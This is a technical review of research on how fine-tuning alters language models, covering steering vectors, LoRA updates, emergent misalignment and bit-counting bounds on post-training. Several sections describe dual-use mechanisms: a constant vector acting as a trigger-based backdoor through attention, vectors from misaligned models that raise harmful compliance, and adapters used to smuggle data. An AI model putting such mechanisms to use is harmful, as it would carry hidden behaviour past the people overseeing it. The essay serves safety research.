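The method starts by running the base and fine-tuned models on the same text and subtracting the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's at the same layer and token. Adila and colleagues call these differences oracle vectors. Adding them to the base model's activations reproduces the fine-tuned activations by construction, so the informative test is whether one fixed vector can replace them all.

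Researchers usually start by using cosine similarity to check whether the activation differences between the fine-tuned and base models point the same way. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the differences (4, 0) and (0.1, 0) have a cosine of 1 even though one is 40 times as long as the other. Cosines near 1 therefore show only that fine-tuning acts like a rank-one update, which adds one direction in varying amounts. To test whether a constant amount is enough, researchers add the direction to the base model at a fixed strength and see whether the behaviour appears.

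### Out-of-context reasoning

Sometimes a fine-tuned model answers questions by combining facts scattered across its training data, although the questions look nothing like that data. This is called out-of-context reasoning. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for its cause in Gemma 3 12B, using four tasks from earlier research:

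- **Risk.** The model learns to choose the risky option every time, or the safe one, without labels saying which is which. The test is whether it then describes itself as risk-seeking or cautious.
- **Cities.** The model learns distances and compass directions between "City 12345" and other cities. It then has to name the city and answer questions about it.
- **Functions.** The model learns to predict the outputs of a Python function with a meaningless name, and then has to describe the function.
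- **Backdoor.** The model learns to take risks only when a trigger appears in the prompt. It then has to report that it has a backdoor.

The experiments used rank-64 LoRA updates, either on the MLPs of every layer or on one matrix in a single layer. For the risk task, updating a single layer in the middle of the model worked as well as updating every layer. For cities and functions, the updates to every layer mostly failed the test, probably because they overfitted. With an update to layer 2 alone, the model learned the function 3x + 2 well enough to describe it, and an update to layer 15 had some success with Tokyo.

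Wang, Engels and colleagues then recorded the vector each single-layer update added at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They report the cosines between these vectors for every task except the backdoor, and nearly all have an absolute value close to 1. Each of these updates could have used up to 64 directions but used essentially one, even on the unrelated text.

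The abstract describes this as adding a constant steering vector, but the cosines don't establish that the vector is constant. They are absolute values, so two additions that point in opposite directions also count as aligned. The body of the paper states more carefully that the update adds the vector conditionally.

Adding the direction at a constant strength is a better test. Wang, Engels and colleagues extracted the direction from the update, either by taking the main direction of the additions or by averaging them, and scaled it to the average strength. On the function task, these vectors matched LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well. Vectors trained directly did at least as well as LoRA on the risk, city and function tasks.

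However, the vectors had some advantage because the researchers chose the tokens at which to add them. For cities and functions, they added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, and for risk only at the last token before the answer. Adding a vector in an early layer wherever "City 12345" appears is close to giving that name a new embedding. The LoRA update acts on every token, so training also had to determine where it would have an effect.

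Wang, Engels and colleagues suggest that the base model already represents concepts such as caution, and that its later layers use these representations for many purposes. Fine-tuning would then only have to find the right vector. The direction from the model trained to play safe fits this explanation, since the words it made most likely included "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several other languages. But the direction for Tokyo did not correspond to any recognisable words.

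The directly trained vectors fit the explanation less well. For a city or function, the obvious candidate vector is the activation for the real name minus the activation for the code name, and it works in early layers. But the trained vectors had low cosine similarity with it, and vectors trained with different random seeds had low similarity with each other. Quite different vectors can evidently produce the same behaviour, perhaps because later layers turn them into similar states. Finding one direction that works therefore doesn't show that it is the only one.

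### How a constant vector can act as a backdoor

One constant vector, always added at the final token, taught the model the backdoor task of taking risks when the trigger was present and playing safe when it was not. Accuracy was close to 100% on new examples of the same kind, even though a task that requires different behavior for different prompts seems to need more than a constant vector.

The likely explanation is attention. Adding v to the residual stream changes the final token's query by W_Q v, where W_Q is the query matrix. Ignoring normalisation, this changes the attention score of token j by

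(W_Q v) · k_j / √d_k.

Suppose the value at the trigger token happens to point towards risky behaviour, and v is chosen so that W_Q v matches the trigger's key. If the final token attended equally to ten tokens, one of them the trigger, and adding v raises the trigger's attention score by 4, the trigger's share of attention rises from 10% to 86%. The model then copies much more of the risky value into the final token. In a prompt without the trigger, no key matches, so adding v has little effect on attention.

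To test this, Wang, Engels and colleagues replaced the steered model's queries at the final token with those from the base model. When they did this at every layer, the trigger stopped working. This shows that the changed queries are necessary, but not that the trigger's value points towards risk. The researchers call their evidence preliminary.

When asked about the backdoor, both the steered model and the model with LoRA did worse than the untrained one. The task therefore doesn't show that LoRA can produce out-of-context reasoning that a steering vector cannot. It shows that a vector can produce conditional behaviour, but not that it can produce out-of-context reasoning.

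### Models that describe their own training

In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the approach on three models fine-tuned to make risky decisions, write insecure code, or play a word game. In the game, the model tries to get another player to say a secret word, "ring" or "spring", without saying it first. Behavioural self-awareness here means that the model can describe what it learned to do without having been trained to describe it. The table shows the proportion of answers that a grader classified as self-aware.

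| Intervention | Risk | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Main direction extracted from the rank-one update | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The extraction shows that adding the direction at a constant strength works nearly as well as varying the strength with the input. It doesn't show that fine-tuning converges on a single direction, because a rank-one update can add only one. On the word game, both vectors scored lower than the larger LoRA update.

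The scores are also weak evidence of self-knowledge. In one test question, the model must answer in a single word whether it writes secure or insecure code, so a vector that only makes the word "insecure" more likely would do well on it. The vectors for risk and for insecure code were nearly unrelated, with cosines between −0.27 and 0.19, and using either on the other task gave scores of only 0.10 to 0.22. These results fit a push towards a particular subject better than a general ability in the model to describe itself. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may adopt a separate persona for each context.

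### Emergent misalignment and its directions

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues then made clearer examples, or "model organisms", by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner, Soligo and colleagues found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and showed that a single rank-one LoRA update can cause it.

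Soligo, Turner and colleagues also found similar directions in separately fine-tuned models and used them to suppress misalignment across models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) asked whether the same parts of each model produce these directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on the medical, financial and sports data, and ranked its attention heads by how far each one moved the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three models.

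Restoring the original outputs of each model's top five attention heads reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial one and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports one. Doing the same for random heads in the same layers had little effect on average. The test used only nine prompts, but the differences are large. They suggest that attention, whose output depends on the context, produces much of the misalignment in these models. The models may share a direction but add it in varying amounts.

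The method may partly explain the overlap between the models. Haseeb and Tahir estimated all three misalignment directions from the same pairs of good and bad answers, which the medical model had written. Three versions of one model would tend to represent the same texts similarly, however they were fine-tuned.

Persona vectors avoid some of the circularity of explaining a fine-tuned model with a direction extracted from it. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method of Chen, Arditi and colleagues starts from a plain-language description of a character trait and automatically computes an averaged steering vector for it. Developers can then monitor movement along this vector, or subtract it if fine-tuning has introduced an unwanted trait.

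*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used an honesty vector from the original Llama-3.3-70B to steer a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning had raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered an honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering reduced the misalignment and raised honesty above its original level. The honesty direction therefore still works after fine-tuning, but this doesn't mean that fine-tuning caused the misalignment by moving the model along it, because steering could also reduce misalignment that arose in another way.

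### Steering vectors taken from misaligned models

Cao and colleagues tested whether a vector can cause misalignment in the original model. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, averaged the activation differences over the tokens of coding prompts, and added the resulting vectors to the original models. The table shows what percentage of answers to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, were harmful and coherent.

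| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00 | 19.81 | 23.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32 | 13.42 | 19.81 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.00 | 11.50 | 18.21 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60 | 21.73 | 57.51 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.88 | 1.92 | 11.18 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.24 | 0.64 | 20.45 |

The vectors also had a larger effect than fine-tuning on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause a comparable increase, so the result depends on what the models learned and not only on the disturbance from adding a vector.

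Cao and colleagues conclude that steering with a vector can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning the vector came from. However, the higher rates are a problem for using these vectors as evidence about how fine-tuning works. On StrongREJECT, the fine-tuned Gemma and Llama models barely showed harmful behaviour and were no more harmful than the originals, yet their vectors made the original models much more harmful.

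One reason is that the vectors were much stronger than the change they came from. The researchers multiplied the average difference by three and added it at several neighbouring layers. Each layer's difference already includes much of the difference from the layer below, so the additions accumulate. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B with other settings, adding the average difference at its actual size gave a rate of 0.32%, while multiplying it by 2.5 gave 37.38%. Multiplying it by five reduced the rate to zero, but only because the model had stopped writing coherent answers.

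The effect also increased as Cao and colleagues kept more directions in the vectors, and levelled off at about ten. A few directions accounted for much of the effect, but a single direction did not account for all of it.

Cao and colleagues note that emergent misalignment differs from an ordinary jailbreak, because a misaligned model may still refuse openly harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to innocent questions. But both of their main tests consist of openly harmful requests, so they mainly measure how often a model stops refusing and provide less evidence about the broad change in character that made emergent misalignment notable.

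### Readable traces of narrow training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for a constant change in activations on text unrelated to the training topic. For each of 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they averaged the activation differences at the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. The models included some trained on false facts, some trained to give bad advice, and some trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game.

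Depending on the model and type of training, 20% to 80% of the words most closely associated with the averages were relevant to the training topic. Adding an average back to the fine-tuned model, to exaggerate the change, made it write about that topic in answer to unrelated prompts. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk and doubling one's return with high-growth stocks.

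They also gave these clues to another language model and asked it to work out how each model had been trained. It identified the general topic in 91% of cases when allowed to ask the original and fine-tuned models five questions. Without the clues, it identified the topic in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing "baking" all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This worsened predictions on the training documents but improved predictions on ordinary web text in a Qwen and a Llama model, though not in a Gemma model.

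Mixing ordinary web text into the training data largely removed the traces. One web text for every ten training documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the investigating model could no longer reliably identify the topic. The web text also made the false facts noticeably harder for Llama 3.2 1B to learn, but this effect was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore learn much the same facts without such a prominent constant direction. The direction seems to come largely from the uniformity of the training set rather than from what the model needs to learn.

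### Preference training as an offset

The idea that alignment training adds a direction and leaves the rest of the model in place goes back at least to *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024). The paper studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. It used DPO to make GPT-2 Medium less toxic, with about 24,600 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations available for training. The model's average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic language fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

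An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. Lee and colleagues identified neurons whose vectors promote insults and swear words. DPO hardly changed these vectors, but the neurons became less active because small changes throughout the earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates them. Lee and colleagues call this shift an offset and conclude that DPO bypasses the toxic neurons instead of removing them. When they multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, toxicity returned to 0.458.

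Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that toxic neurons explain only a small part of the reduction in toxicity. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to their average activity after DPO and compared the result with DPO itself. At the last layer, they also tried subtracting one direction taken from a classifier that detects toxic text.

| Model | Original | DPO | Only the toxic neurons changed | One direction subtracted |
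|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.310 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.350 |

The toxic neurons account for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest comes from small changes across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half of them contribute less to toxicity and the others contribute more, which produces a net reduction.

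This corrects the claim about which neurons matter but is consistent with much of the offset account, since thousands of neurons can each contribute a little to the same offset. Subtracting one direction achieved between 50% and 94% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, though it reduced fluency slightly more. The correction also doesn't affect the finding that the toxic neurons remain and can easily be reactivated. However, Yang and colleagues measured changes only along the toxicity direction, so their analysis cannot show whether DPO also changed the model in other ways.

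Raina and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, make a more general claim, that DPO acts like a steering vector and that one direction dominates its effect in the upper layers. The argument starts from the last hidden state h. The difference in log-probability between a preferred token y⁺ and a rejected token y⁻ is

h · (e⁺ − e⁻),

where e⁺ and e⁻ are the output vectors of the two tokens. For this pair, moving h along e⁺ − e⁻ is the most direct way to favour the preferred token.

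But Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that this direction changes with the pair of tokens. Using one direction for all examples requires a further approximation, which holds for small changes. For whole answers, the formula is exact only at the token where the two answers first differ.

Toxicity data is unusually favourable to a common direction. Suppose one example pairs the preferred word "work" with a rejected swear word, and another pairs "cow" with the same swear word. If the output vectors of different words are perpendicular and equally long, the directions from the swear word to each preferred word have a cosine of 0.5, because both lead away from the swear word. Averaging over many such examples nearly cancels the contributions of the preferred words and leaves a direction away from swearing. If the rejected words also differed between examples, the directions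 would be unrelated and their average would be close to zero.

### The selection problem

Most of the models in these studies were trained in ways that favour a single direction. Their training data covered one subject or rewarded one trait. Many were fine-tuned with LoRA rather than on all their weights, and in the clearest cases the researchers confined the update to the one layer that worked best. Production post-training, by contrast, combines many subjects and several kinds of training, and has to teach a model to behave differently in different situations.

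Minder and colleagues used the same method to look for traces of ordinary chat tuning and found few or none. Models adapted to a broader specialist field had traces that were weaker than those from narrow fine-tuning but still partly detectable. When a model had received chat tuning and then narrow fine-tuning, the narrow topic dominated the difference from the base model. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for models with broader training.

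Chat tuning could still make a simple change despite the lack of a trace, because averaging over random web text can detect only a change that is present nearly everywhere. If training makes a model refuse dangerous requests and answer harmless ones more fully, the differences may point in opposite directions on the two kinds of request and cancel out in the average. Haseeb and Tahir cite work by Arditi and colleagues, who found a single direction that controls refusal. But a direction that controls one behaviour may be only a small part of what post-training changed.

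A fairer test would compare a base model with its fully post-trained version on many kinds of prompt and count the directions needed to account for the differences. It would then add those directions to the base model at their natural strength and check a wide range of behaviours, including those not used to find the directions.

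## How much information a post-training change carries, and what that bounds

Emergent misalignment shows that a rank-one update can change a model's behaviour on many subjects. One can measure the size of such a change by the number of bits needed to store it, which limits how much new information it can add, or by how far it moves the model's outputs from those of the original, which limits how far behaviour can shift. A change can be small by one measure and large by the other, so a safety argument has to use the measure that limits the risk it addresses.

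### Prompts, vectors and weight updates in bits

A string of k bits can distinguish 2^k possibilities, so choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. For the table, we assume a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and 16 bits for each trained number.

| Change | Bits |
|---|---|
| Hard prompt of 100 tokens | 1,700 |
| Steering vector at one layer | 65,500 |
| Rank-one update to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 131,000 |
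| Soft prompt of 100 vectors | 6.6 million |
| Rank-one update to every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B | about 48 million |

These are file sizes, which are usually larger than the amount of information the files contain. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that typical training text carries around one bit of information per token for a language model that predicts it. By that measure, 100 tokens of ordinary prose contain about 100 bits, not 1,700.

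Trained parameters also hold less than 16 bits each. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained adapters on frozen models to memorise sequences of 64 tokens. Each token was picked at random from 2,048 and so carries 11 bits, which gives 704 bits per sequence, and knowing other texts does not help to predict them. If the trained model can encode a sequence in 300 bits, it must have stored the other 404. On a model with 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, rank-16 LoRA 3.40, rank-one LoRA 2.39 and a soft prompt 0.19. Adapters on the MLP matrices stored 51% more per parameter than adapters of about the same size on the attention matrices.

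Tan and colleagues found that an adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter even on a randomly initialised model, once they let training rescale the model's output scores. Capacity in this sense is room for arbitrary data and depends little on what the base model knows.

The figures measure how much information training stored, so they are not an upper limit on what an adapter can hold. Someone who wanted to smuggle data out in an adapter could write it directly into all 16 bits of each number. Any guarantee about what a published adapter cannot leak therefore has to be based on the size of the file.

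### The counting bound

Take a fixed model and a fixed rule for turning a string of k bits into a change, such as a prompt or a set of adapter weights. There are at most 2^k such strings, so training can produce at most 2^k different functions, however it searches among them. Now write N yes-or-no questions and decide the correct answers by tossing a fair coin. Any one function that answers deterministically gets all N right with probability 2^(−N). The probability that at least one of the 2^k functions does so is at most the sum of their separate probabilities:

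2^k × 2^(−N) = 2^(k−N).

For a prompt of 1,700 bits and 1,720 questions, this probability is 2^(−20), or about one in a million. Searching for a better prompt cannot improve these odds, because the sum already includes every prompt of that length.

The argument also covers imperfect answers. For an error rate ε below one half, at most 2^(H(ε)N) answer sheets differ from a given one on no more than εN questions, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). The bound becomes 2^(k − (1 − H(ε))N). At 90% accuracy, 1 − H(ε) is 0.53, so the 1,700-bit prompt is very unlikely to reach that accuracy on many more than 3,200 random questions.

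The bound assumes that the answers are independent of the base model. If they follow a pattern the model can compute, a few bits may be enough. For example, a one-line prompt specifies whether each of the first 2,000 digits of π is odd or even, although the sequence looks random.

The bound also doesn't limit how far behaviour can shift. A single bit can select between "answer normally" and "give the opposite answer". That makes only two of the 2^N possible answer sheets available, but the two differ on every question. The counting bound could therefore support the claim that an update is too small to contain a particular private database, but not the claim that it is too small to make a model dangerous.

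### From counting to a guarantee about new inputs

If a small update cannot fit many random labels, then a small update that does well on many training examples is probably fitting a pattern that also holds for new ones. This reasoning did not work with older generalisation bounds for neural networks. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that those bounds depended on everything a network could represent, and networks are often flexible enough to fit random labels. Newer bounds depend on how far one can compress the trained solution.

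Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Suppose there are m training prompts and the update compresses to C bits. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy on new prompts from the same source is no lower than accuracy on the training prompts minus

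√[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m],

apart from small corrections for estimating the training accuracy from samples. The term C ln 2 is the logarithm of 2^C, the number of functions in the counting argument. With 5,000 bits, 450,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 6 percentage points. With 7 million bits it is more than 200 points, so the bound is useless.

Zhu and colleagues therefore needed a very small update. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with rank-64 LoRA, then trained a much smaller update to imitate the result and rounded each of its numbers to one of five values. With the small update, the model kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy it had with the larger one. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's and 6 to 11 points below the accuracy measured with the small update. Even a rank-one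 LoRA update to the same model was too large to give a useful bound.

Of the bounds based on bits, this one comes closest to a usable safety guarantee. If a program could check whether an answer is harmless, the same formula would limit the average rate of harmful answers. But it assumes that future prompts resemble the training prompts, and an attacker's prompts will not resemble them. It is also too coarse for rare failures. With this formula, shrinking the penalty for a 5,000-bit update to one in 10,000 would take about 170 billion prompts. Sharper formulas for rare failures would still need tens of millions.

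### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how few bits are enough to make a model good at a task. A task T consists of possible inputs, their probabilities and a rule for scoring answers. The complexity of reaching score δ with access to a model's weights θ is

C(T_δ | θ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T.

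A program that solves school mathematics problems from scratch presumably has to be very long, because it must handle language as well as arithmetic. If the program can use a pretrained language model, a short one may be enough. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that pretrained weights make short programs sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

No algorithm can compute the shortest length in general. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead built many programs and measured each one. A program consists of a Python script and, in most cases, a data file, which can hold three kinds of content:

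- **A prompt.** The file contains a few worked examples, compressed by the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so predictable text is cheap. The script decompresses the examples and puts them before each question.
- **Training data.** The file contains a subset of the training examples. The script decompresses one batch, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. Later examples cost less if the model has learned to predict them.
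- **An adapter.** The file contains LoRA weights at 16 bits each, or at a lower precision chosen during training.

The length depends only on the finished program, not on the work of finding it, so an adapter trained on a huge data set adds no more to the length than one of the same size trained on ten examples.

The experiments used three pretrained open models, SmolLM3-3B, Olmo3-7B and Olmo3-32B. Without adaptation, they scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs brought little further improvement. For translation from English to French, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training data at medium lengths and adapters at the longest.

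Most of the 4,358 bits are code. The Python script takes 3,704 bits in the prompt programs and 2,832 in the data programs, which leaves at most about 1,500 bits to describe the task. The total excludes the code for Python and its libraries, which count as part of the computer. Choosing a different computer provably changes every length by at most a constant. But a constant of a few thousand bits could double the length of this program, though it would be trivial for one of several gigabytes.

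At the other extreme, SmolLM3's accuracy on GSM8K kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. This is roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight, which suggests that the program stored every fine-tuned weight. A far shorter program should exist, because it could store the compressed training set, which takes about 30 million bits (4 megabytes), and repeat the training. The upper bounds can therefore be very loose, and the 6.2-gigabyte figure is poor evidence that the task needs that much information.

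### What post-training does to task complexity

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared versions of the same model from different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo3-7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pre-training, it could reach 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, it was already close to its best score with a program of about 10,000 bits, and longer programs barely helped. They conclude that post-training greatly reduces the complexity of reaching high scores.

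SmolLM3 and Olmo3 needed little further help on GSM8K and IFEval, the other test in the comparison, partly because the post-training data of both models already included training data for these tasks.

The collapse also doesn't show that post-training added little information. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, or about 150 gigabytes of text. Whatever the model learned from them is now in its weights, where a program can use it without getting longer. Measuring what post-training added would require the shortest program that makes the pretrained model as good as the post-trained one. None of the programs did this for SmolLM3 on GSM8K. The best reached 58.4%, while the post-trained model could reach 82.8%.

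In a safety assessment, finding a short program proves that a skill is easy to unlock, but failing to find one after a long search is little evidence that the skill is hard to unlock, because a short program may still exist. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest assessing the release of a model's weights by how much the weights reduce the complexity of an unsafe task, C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ). But experiments give only upper bounds on both terms, and the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

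### Reasoning with 13 trained numbers

Even rank-one LoRA needs about 3 million numbers for an 8-billion-parameter model. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, avoid this with a method called TinyLoRA. It takes the directions from the frozen weights and trains only how to combine them. Any matrix W can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where the columns of U and V are directions and Σ holds their strengths. TinyLoRA keeps the two strongest directions and adds

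UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

to W. The P_i are fixed random 2 × 2 matrices, and training sets only the numbers v_i. All the matrices in the model can share the same v_i, so the whole update can be as small as one number.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by supervised training on worked solutions.

| Trained numbers | Bits, at 16 each | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
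|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 208 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 1,920 | 95% | 84% |

The untrained model's score on GSM8K is uncertain. Elsewhere the paper gives it as 88.2%, a figure from an earlier study, which would mean that training 13 numbers added only about 3 or 4 points. Harder problems give better evidence. On six tests, the untrained model averaged 40.3% and full fine-tuning raised this to 55.2%. Training on competition mathematics gave an average of 50.1% with 13 numbers, about two thirds of the full gain, and 53.2% with 196. The scores for the untrained and fully fine-tuned models also come from the earlier study, so differences in testing may explain some of the differences in scores.

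The counting bound rules out memorisation of the GSM8K answers, because 208 bits spread over about 7,500 training problems come to less than 0.03 bits per problem. The update also has very little room for a new method of solving problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, perhaps towards longer answers. Their experiment doesn't test this explanation against others. A small update could also make a model combine its existing skills in a new way, which is more than a change of style.

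The number of trained parameters needed depends on the base model. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models for the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pre-training. Larger models also needed smaller updates. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a similar pattern for supervised training. Training on 29 worked solutions from DeepSeek R1 recovered much of the reasoning performance in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions improved little or got worse.

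The effect also appears when the trained parameters are chosen at random. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 such parameters could recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Across several task types and model families, the share recovered followed a logistic, or S-shaped, curve as the number of trained parameters grew.

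A small percentage of a model's parameters can still hold a lot of information. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the effect of reinforcement learning as low-dimensional because a rank-32 LoRA update with 0.27% to 0.49% of the model's parameters matched reinforcement learning on GSM8K and MATH-500. For a model with 7 billion parameters, 0.27% is 19 million numbers, or about 300 million bits. It is more striking that 100 problems were enough to train the update to imitate the tuned model.

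These results suggest that limiting the size of an update is a weak safeguard. Suppose a company let customers fine-tune its model by changing only 100 numbers. If dangerous skills respond to training as school mathematics does, the restriction would hardly help. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, so this remains a conjecture.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

Morris and colleagues needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to get the same performance from supervised training. This is probably because supervised training teaches the model to reproduce every token of a worked solution, including irrelevant details, while reinforcement learning uses only whether the final answer was right.

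Thinking Machines Lab turned this into a bound. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each generated solution changes the weights by

G = S × A.

S is the direction that makes the solution more likely, and A is the solution's reward minus the average reward. S depends on the model and the solution it produced. Given those, S adds no information about how the grader assigns rewards, so anything the update reveals about the grader comes through A. If A can take B values, it carries at most log₂ B bits, or one bit if there are two values. It carries less if some values are more likely than others. A right-or-wrong reward gives 0.81 bits if the model solves a quarter of the problems, 0.08 bits if it solves 1%, and nothing if it always fails.

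In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab used about 10,000 problems from MATH with 32 solutions to each, which gives at most 320,000 bits of information. A rank-one update to Llama-3.1-8B can hold about 6 million bits, assuming 2 bits per parameter, an earlier estimate that roughly agrees with the measurements of Tan and colleagues. LoRA should therefore have more than enough capacity, and even rank-one updates matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K and MATH.

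Supervised training uses up an adapter's capacity much faster. At one bit per token, 1,000 solutions of 1,000 tokens each contain about a million bits. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets but learned more slowly once the data exceeded its capacity, starting with the lowest-rank adapters. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse than adapters of similar size on the MLPs, as in the memorisation tests.

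The one-bit argument limits only the information about the grader that enters the weights. S can also carry information about the training problems and the model's own random choices. The argument applies only to methods that use a single reward per solution, and other kinds of reinforcement learning could extract more.

Tan and colleagues tested the difference by planting secret numbers in the answers of some training examples. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% of the information in eight-digit secrets. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret and so got no reward for it. Even without secrets, when both methods reached the same accuracy on three-digit addition, supervised training had stored about three times as much information specific to its examples as reinforcement learning had.

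This is some reassurance that training on rewards alone will not teach a model a long password or a private document, but not that it will leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The limit of 320,000 bits is more than 1,000 times the 208 bits that were enough to change how a model does mathematics.

### Telling elicitation from teaching

If a little training makes a model good at something dangerous, evaluators want to know whether the training taught the skill or merely elicited it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure for this. During the first pass through n training examples, one records the model's loss on each example just before training on it. In bits, this loss is the cost of sending the correct answer to someone who has the same model. Excess description length is the total, minus what n new examples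 would cost with the finished model:

EDL = Σ_i loss_i − n × (average loss of the finished model on new examples).

If the losses on four examples are 5, 3, 1 and 1 bits, and the finished model's average loss is 1 bit per example, then EDL is 10 − 4 = 6 bits. EDL is about zero for random labels, because memorising them does not help with new examples. It therefore counts only information that generalises, unlike the storage measurements of Tan and colleagues.

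In the toy models of Donoway and colleagues, eliciting a skill takes few examples, because they only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities to use. Teaching a skill can take many more. If a task consists of 100 separate facts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. The information gained per example can rise as the model approaches full coverage and then fall. Learning the format of the answers also produces a rapid early gain, which can look like elicitation of the skill itself. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the loss only on the answer.

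A yes-or-no label can provide many bits if it is surprising enough, but it provides at most one bit on average. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", then seeing "yes" provides 10 bits. This happens only once in 1,024 times, so the average is about 0.01 bits. They overstate how much a label provides when they argue that a single yes-or-no label can identify which of m rules is correct and so provide log₂ m bits, even when that is more than one. Their formal version assumes that exactly one rule fits the label and that the rules are spread evenly over the possible labels. Under these assumptions, m must equal the number of labels, which is two, so the label provides only one bit.

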